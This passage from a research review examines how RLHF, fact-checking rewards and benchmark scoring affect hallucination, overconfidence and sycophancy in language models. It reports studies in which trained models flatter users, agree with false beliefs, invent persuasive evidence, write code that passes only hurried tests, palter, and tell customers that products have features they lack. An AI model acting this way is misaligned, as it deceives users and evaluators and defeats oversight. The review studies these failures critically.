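| 43% | 50% | 0 | Even |
| 60% | 38% | −0.49 | 134 to 1 for "I don't know" |

Under these assumptions, RLHF reduces fabrication if labelers catch more than about 43% of errors and increases it if they catch fewer.

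The example also assumes that the reward model can distinguish false answers from true ones. If it can't, it will give all detailed answers similar scores. Labelers rightly prefer a true answer to "I don't know", and those choices would then raise the scores of false answers too. Labelers would therefore have to catch more than 43% of errors.

### Confidence without knowledge

Preference training can also change how sure a model appears. GPT-4 was much less well calibrated after post-training, but this doesn't show that the reward model was the cause.

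In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to stated confidence. They took pairs of better and worse answers from a standard test set and gave each answer a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two answers were identical except for this score, the reward models consistently favoured the more confident one, even when the answer was the worse of its original pair. A model trained with such a reward model can therefore earn a higher reward by claiming to be sure.

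On a set of common-sense questions, the stated confidence of SFT models was spread across the scale, while that of versions trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO) or direct preference optimization (DPO) was mostly near the top.

It is less clear that their calibration got worse. Leng and colleagues used expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

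$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ the total. They write that PPO worsened calibration, but for Llama3-8B the error fell on nine of 12 tests. For Mistral-7B, it rose on five of the six tests where the model answered directly, each time by less than 0.02.

A model can improve on this measure and still be overconfident, as Llama3-8B did on school mathematics problems. When it reasoned step by step, PPO raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its calibration error from 0.44 to 0.26. If it had always claimed complete certainty, its error would have equalled its share of wrong answers, 0.45 before PPO and 0.26 after. The model was right more often after PPO, but its stated confidence was still almost uninformative.

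Another measure, AUC, confirms this across the tests. AUC is the probability that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama3-8B scored between 0.49 and 0.68 on every test, before and after PPO.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies that needed no new human labels. In one, they retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. In the other, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score during training to

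$$r' = r + 2\,(r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5),$$

where $r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ a running average of such scores, and $s$ the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Claiming confidence then pays only for answers that score above average. On the common-sense questions, the two remedies cut Llama3-8B's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.12 and 0.05. AUC stayed between 0.56 and 0.58, which suggests that the model mainly became less confident overall and did not learn which of its answers to doubt.

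Newer reasoning models have a similar fault. They state right answers and guesses with the same certainty, according to MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*.

### Agreeing with the user

A model may also give a false answer because the user has suggested it, which is one form of sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In the existing preference data it examined, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. People and reward models usually, but not always, preferred correct answers to well-written sycophantic ones, and optimising against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful.

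Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when they would be. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones. Under the optimal policy, the probability of agreement changes by

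$$p(1-p)\,\frac{m_1 - m_0}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement becomes more common if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$ and rarer if it is smaller. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If $m_1$ is twice $m_0$, a model that agrees half the time will end up agreeing 67% of the time, but one that agrees 1% of the time will reach only 2%. Because $r$ is in an exponent, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make agreement more common even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

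Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each of many factual questions on which the user had expressed a false belief or challenged the model's answer. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. With best-of-N sampling, increasing N made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

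Reward optimisation therefore pushed the model towards the truth on most prompts and away from it on a large minority. The net effect can still be harmful, since a model trained with PPO in the same study was more sycophantic overall than the SFT model. Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. They proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it, and the method needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training.

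Sycophancy can't all come from human feedback, because models can have it before any post-training, though the evidence on base models conflicts. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later rerun of part of that work on OpenAI's base models. The rerun found little or no sycophancy in them and clear agreement only in later instruction-tuned models.

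Yao and colleagues think part of the disagreement comes from counting how often a model changes its answer. By this count, a model can look less sycophantic only because it was more confident in its answer to begin with. They measured a model's lead, the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests, and how much the suggestion reduces this lead. If a base model has a lead of 1 and its fine-tuned version has a lead of 3, a suggestion that reduces both leads by 2 changes only the base model's answer.

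They used this measure on 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, and found that deferring to claims in the prompt and giving up a correct answer after the user objects have different origins. All the base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when the user objected only with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their correct answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often than its base.

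That includes the versions with only SFT, so preference training can't be the only cause of the second behaviour either, though it may still strengthen it. Yao and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which models' tendency to give way to similar challenges grew mainly during the preference stage, and one in which small base models abandoned about half their answers when challenged.

All these measurements are of models' answers. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that sycophancy research doesn't test how people perceive the answers.

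### The GPT-4o rollback

Sycophancy became a public problem for OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

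OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

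If that is right, one reward was restraining sycophancy while another encouraged it. Users who rate an answer to their own question may be especially likely to reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture something similar about labelers who write their own prompts. A labeler who shares the false belief in a prompt will tend to prefer an answer that endorses it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

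OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy because the company used people's approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Afterwards it said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch.

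### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes false answers harder to detect. They began with two SFT models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. They then used PPO to train the question-answering model against either of two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

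For the programs, the researchers used an automatic reward based on how a hurried person would test them. People in a pilot study had typically checked each program with two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

New evaluators then judged whether the answers were right. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. PPO barely improved the models' accuracy, but it increased the share of answers that people approved. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, and show how often evaluators accepted those wrong answers.

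| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and its invented evidence became more believable. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The faulty programs became harder to read but passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

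Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how much the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF. They examined its code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage, so they had no basis for rewarding correct answers. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each passage. GPT-4o judged this too little to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model, the resulting model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

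They then repeated this version of the experiment with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes, and PPO raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but hid most of each passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the information available during training mattered.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers responded that they had left the passages out deliberately, because human judges often have limited information too. The critics replied that the paper doesn't mention this choice, and that human judges in the earlier work it drew on had other ways to check an argument. They also noted that about a third of the programming problems were cut short, but did not repeat that experiment.

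The critics did not repeat the human evaluation either, so they haven't shown that PPO's remaining errors were easy to spot. Their accuracy figure also needs some caution. The starting model did no better than chance on the two-choice questions, and the critics thought more SFT would have improved it. A stronger SFT model would have left PPO less to gain.

Together, the two sets of results fit the invented example. A reward model without access to the evidence catches almost no errors, and training against it produced persuasive wrong answers. Training produced more correct answers when the reward model had the evidence. Developers who ask labelers to judge claims they can't check are closer to the first case.

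### Contradicting a fact in the prompt

Missing information can't explain every failure. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a shopping assistant whose prompt listed the features of three products, while the customer could see only the prices. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. In each of 1,200 scenarios, they varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. Another language model classified what the assistant told the customer.

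| What the assistant's prompt showed | Told the customer the feature was there, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases were equally common, claims that the product had the feature would have been true 73% of the time before RLHF and 39% afterwards. The false claims are closed-domain hallucinations. Meanwhile, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

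Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had lost track of the facts or had just stopped reporting them. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and took the probability it gave to a statement being true as its internal belief, $p$. They then compared this with its claim to the customer, $y$, which was 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", using what they call the Bullshit Index:

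$$\text{BI} = 1 - |\text{corr}(p, y)|.$$

The index is 0 if a model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score 0, because the lies would depend on the beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, and the researchers concluded that the model still largely knew the facts but was less committed to reporting them. The index doesn't show why it rose. A model that had learned to praise every product would also score high, because its claims would no longer vary.

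RLHF also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as advertising a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its risks. Before RLHF, paltering and unverified claims reduced the value of customers' choices by similar amounts. After RLHF, the estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, and it became the most damaging of the four kinds of misleading language studied. Human raters often disagreed about which responses belonged to each kind, so these figures are less reliable than those for claims about a listed feature.

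The comparison isolates the effect of RLHF well, because it uses the same model before and after training. But the reward was an unusually poor guide to the truth, because it measured satisfaction during the conversation, before a disappointed customer could have complained. On two broader sets of prompts, one covering advice from many kinds of assistant and the other covering political questions, the same RLHF models used misleading language only about 4 to 10 percentage points more often than before the training.

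## 2023 to 2026: rewards that check facts

Because human raters miss many false claims, several teams since 2023 have rewarded models for accuracy, using programs that check their claims against reference texts or known answers. In the earlier WebGPT and GopherCite projects, people judged the answers with the evidence in front of them, but in these newer projects no person judges the answers. Fact-checking rewards don't predict human preferences, so their successes aren't evidence that the reward models used in ordinary RLHF reduce hallucination.

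### Preference pairs from Wikipedia

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2024), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of human fact-checkers, who take about nine minutes to check one model-written biography. They had Llama-1-7B write ten short biographies of each of 288 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, and a small model fine-tuned for fact-checking decided whether the person's Wikipedia article supported each claim. A biography's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported.

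Ten biographies make 45 pairs. The team marked the higher-scoring biography in each pair as the preferred answer and left out ties. They then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on all the biographies, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO) on the pairs. They did the same with answers to medical questions. The table shows the average number of claims per answer from 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models.

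| Llama-2 model | Biographies: correct claims | Biographies: wrong claims | Medical: correct claims | Medical: wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama-2-Chat, Meta's RLHF model | 21.4 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| DPO on pairs scored with Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| DPO on pairs scored by model confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

Training on the Wikipedia pairs cut wrong claims by more than half compared with SFT and raised the number of correct ones, so the model didn't improve by saying less. But the same scoring method was used to choose the training pairs and to score the test, so some of the gain may come from claims that score well without being correct. The writing also seems to have become less fluent, as GPT-4 judged this model's text more fluent than the SFT model's in only 33% of 100 comparisons.

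The method in the last row used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. If 14 answers were 1955 and six were 1953, the claim scored 0.7, the share of the most common answer. This works when the model's wrong answers vary. It can't catch a popular misconception that the model repeats every time. In biographies, it also removed some correct claims along with the wrong ones.

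### How ordinary training added false claims

In the 2024 paper *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues measured how each stage of ordinary training affects factual accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers. They then had the fine-tuned model rate its own answers for how well they followed instructions, and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. The table shows how the models did when asked for biographies of 183 people.

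| Llama-2 70B model | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| SFT on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| SFT, then ordinary DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

SFT doubled the number of wrong claims. Ordinary DPO then made the biographies longer, and only about 30% of the net increase in claims was correct. On two other sets of factual questions, ordinary DPO raised the share of correct claims from 38.6% to 41.6% on one and lowered it from 54.4% to 52.9% on the other, but the number of wrong claims rose on both.

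That DPO stage used no human preferences, so it shows the effect of rewarding detailed answers, whatever the source of the reward. Llama-2-Chat, which did learn from human preferences, made the most false claims of all. Yet Tian and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat was more accurate than their SFT model on biographies. They asked for a single paragraph about a well-known person, so a model that tends to write long answers was less likely to run out of facts. The SFT models in the two studies had also learned from different examples, so neither comparison isolates the effect of Meta's RLHF.

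A smaller experiment with Llama-2 7B showed that training on more accurate examples can make a model less accurate. The base model's biographies were 39.1% correct, or 55.4% when it could look things up. Fine-tuning it on the looked-up biographies gave 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for fine-tuning on the unaided ones. DPO with the looked-up biographies marked as better than the unaided ones gave 23.5%. When both biographies in each pair were unaided and an automatic checker chose between them, DPO raised the figure to 41.6%. These results fit John Schulman's argument that training a model on facts it lacks teaches it to guess.

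Lin and colleagues built FLAME around this finding. The model first sorts prompts by whether they call for facts. For factual prompts, SFT uses the base model's own answers instead of human ones. The DPO stage then adds pairs of answers ranked by a fact-checker instead of by the instruction-following score.

FLAME followed instructions about as well as the ordinary model, winning 51.2% of comparisons with it. On biographies, most of its improvement came from the change to SFT, which alone raised the share of correct claims from 42.3% to 46.3%. The fact-checked pairs added another 1.6 points on biographies, but 4.8 and 3.9 points on the other two sets.

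### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced fixed pairs with reinforcement learning, so the checker always judged the model's newest answers. They call their method binary retrieval-augmented reward. Before training, they chose factual questions that people had asked OpenAI's models and saved up to ten relevant web pages for each.

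During training, the model writes a group of answers to each question. For every answer, a search program finds the eight most relevant passages in the saved pages. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then compares the whole answer with the passages. The reward $r$ is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. The algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group by computing

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)},$$

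and makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If two answers out of eight contain no contradiction, those two get $A = 1.73$ and the other six get $-0.58$. As in RLHF, the training includes a KL penalty.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. The optimal policy therefore raises the probabilities of both by the same factor and nearly eliminates wrong answers. If a model starts with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, 60% of answering wrongly and 10% of abstaining, it would end up answering correctly 75% of the time and abstaining 25%. On a harder question, where it starts at 2%, 88% and 10%, it would abstain 83% of the time.

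Chen and colleagues compared this reward with five alternatives on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that had already finished its ordinary training.

| Further training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Average on ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 |
| SFT on the most accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 61.2 |
| DPO on more and less accurate answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 |
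| Reinforcement learning, AI judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 |

The AI judge is the closest of these to an ordinary preference reward, and it made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1 out of 10.

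Rewarding the share of supported claims worked well on hallucination but damaged the model's writing. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the all-or-nothing reward. A model can raise the share by padding its answer with safe but pointless claims. An answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 0.9, and adding ten more true claims raises that to 0.95 without correcting the error, whereas the all-or-nothing reward stays at 0 until the error is gone.

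Most of the improvement on short questions came from declining to answer. The next table breaks down the results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test.

| Test | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

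The model gave slightly fewer correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was almost the same as before training, so it hadn't learned new facts or forgotten old ones. Long answers changed in a similar way. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

The reward doesn't penalize a made-up detail that none of the saved pages mention, because the detail doesn't contradict them. The researchers' test for long answers required support for each claim, so the measured gains don't depend on this loophole. They found that the model gave very short, uninformative answers when the KL penalty was too weak. Their rule was to stop training if the score on any general test fell by more than 10%, which may partly explain why the model kept its other skills.

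### Fewer errors by saying less

Very short answers were a bigger problem in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, in which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models without a KL penalty. A long-form answer earned 1 point if a checker found support for every claim and 0 otherwise. To discourage terse answers, they deducted up to 0.2 points from answers with little information.

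Even 0.2 may be too little. Suppose each claim a model makes is independently correct 95% of the time. An answer with four claims is entirely correct with probability $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$, and one with ten claims with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. The four-claim answer therefore receives a slightly higher reward on average, even after losing the full 0.2.

The table shows claims per answer for Qwen3-4B, calculated from the published averages. In Facts Grounding the model answers from a supplied document, in FactScore it writes biographies, and in LongFact it writes long factual answers from memory.

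| Test | Correct claims before | Correct claims after | Wrong claims before | Wrong claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts Grounding | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| FactScore | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| LongFact | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

On biographies, where most of the original model's claims were false, training removed errors without losing true claims. On the other two tests, most of the original claims were true, and the trained model dropped several true claims for each false one. Losing nearly half the correct content to avoid one error is a serious drawback for someone who wants a thorough summary of a document.

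Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers informative. They rewarded the model when an AI judge rated its answer more informative than the original model's, but this didn't make answers longer, possibly because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge rated the shorter ones higher. They also rewarded the model for making as many claims as the original model. This lengthened the answers but gave the lowest accuracy of the three approaches.

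Their headline accuracy figures also need careful interpretation because a refusal counts as a fully correct answer. The share of entirely correct answers on FactScore rose from 5% to 44%, but the trained model refused about 30% of the questions.

The ability to refuse could also depend on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed that instruction from every test prompt, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions. In their tests on short questions, Chen and colleagues also told their models to abstain when unsure. Neither study therefore shows that users who don't give such an instruction would get the same benefit.

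### Rewards for correct final answers

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train many of them with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code. This reward doesn't use a model of human preference, and it usually doesn't depend on the reasoning that led to the answer. If reasoning models hallucinate more, the cause may therefore be this kind of reward rather than the kind used in RLHF.

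*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) concluded that reasoning models hallucinate more. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) noted that OpenAI had found more hallucination in o3 than in its predecessor o1, but that DeepSeek had reported better factual accuracy for its reasoning model, R1. Both papers compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same family, and got opposite results.

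| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% | Li and Ng |
| HalluQA, truthful answers | 59.1% | 51.1% | Li and Ng |
| HaluEval, spotting the false answer | 70.6% | 51.8% | Li and Ng |
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 23.8% | 28.5% | Yao and colleagues |
| TriviaQA, correct answers | 76.8% | 79.0% | Yao and colleagues |

R1 recalled more facts but was worse at answering questions designed to mislead a model and at judging other answers. "Hallucination" covers both kinds of failure, so the disagreement is partly about what to measure. SimpleQA and TriviaQA scores also don't show how often a model answered wrongly, because abstaining lowers accuracy as much as an error does.

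Yao and colleagues thought the training pipeline was decisive. In their study, all four models given SFT on long reasoning and then reinforcement learning beat their non-reasoning counterparts on both tests. Three models that skipped SFT and had only reinforcement learning mostly got worse, and one of these, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Five models that had only SFT on another model's reasoning also lost accuracy on average. Models with only one of the two stages more often repeated a flawed line of thought or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning.

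These pairs don't isolate the effect of the pipeline. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers compared the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, which measures the benefit of thinking before answering, not of training. The 2026 review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* notes that the data, rewards and optimisation differ between the groups. It proposes training copies of one model with randomly assigned rewards while keeping everything else fixed.

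Li and Ng's evidence has a similar weakness. Four of their six reasoning models were smaller ones fine-tuned on R1's output, with no reinforcement learning of their own, and these did very badly. The 7-billion-parameter version gave truthful answers to only 6.9% of TruthfulQA's questions, compared with 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was a counterexample, beating GPT-4o on all three tests. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but describes the effect of complete training pipelines as still debated.

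Li and Ng also offered a theory of why rewarding only the final answer could cause the problem. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$ and earns 1 point when it does, its average reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

which is 1 when $p$ is 50% but about 10 when $p$ is 1%. On hard questions, the training signal is mostly noise. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal at all, because every attempt earns 0. This explains why a model might stay wrong, but not why it would become less accurate than it was before.

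Their remedy was to check the reasoning too. A verifier compares each sentence of the reasoning with reference text and scores it 1 if the text supports it, $-1$ if the text contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Training then encourages supported sentences even when the final answer is wrong, and discourages contradicted ones even when the answer is right. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its score on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. It also did better on HaluEval than the same model rewarded only for final answers. So reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't have to increase hallucination if the reward also covers facts.

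### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same score as an error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026) that this is a main reason hallucination persists. The paper develops the work that Vempala, one of its four authors, presented in the talk on why models hallucinate.

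The argument begins with pretraining. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Alan Turing developed a statistical method that uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. The researchers use it to derive a lower bound on errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

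Such errors are not inevitable in a finished product. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues count RLHF among the methods that reduce hallucination, and the 2025 version of their paper credited it with reducing popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But developers compete on tests that penalize abstention. Of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, it earned partial credit but might still score lower than an answer with some hallucination.

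They propose penalising wrong answers in tests, much as Goldberg suggested for training. A test would state a confidence threshold $t$ in its instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so answering would raise a model's expected score only if its confidence was above $t$. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the rest, while the other guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong.

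| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −260 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank the guessing model first. In a real example from the published paper, GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, overtook o4-mini once the instructions stated the penalty.

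The survey of benchmarks shows that developers have a reason to build models that guess, but it doesn't measure how much this increases hallucination. OpenAI accepts in its summary of the work with Vempala that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. Chen and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence about incentives, because wrong answers fell sharply when abstaining earned as much as answering correctly.

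### Hallucination rates in 2026

Leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess. The website Live in the Future lists results for three models from spring 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The hallucination rate was 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. All three companies have since released newer models.

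GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate makes sense only as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, since it answered 57% of all questions correctly. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about 37% of all questions and abstained on about 6%. A model with the same accuracy and a 36% hallucination rate would answer about 15% wrongly and abstain on about 28%.

These differences can't be credited to any one stage of training, because the companies' models differ in their pretraining data, rewards and instructions. A developer could lower this rate with a human-preference reward that favours caution, a fact-checking reward or a system prompt with instructions to abstain.
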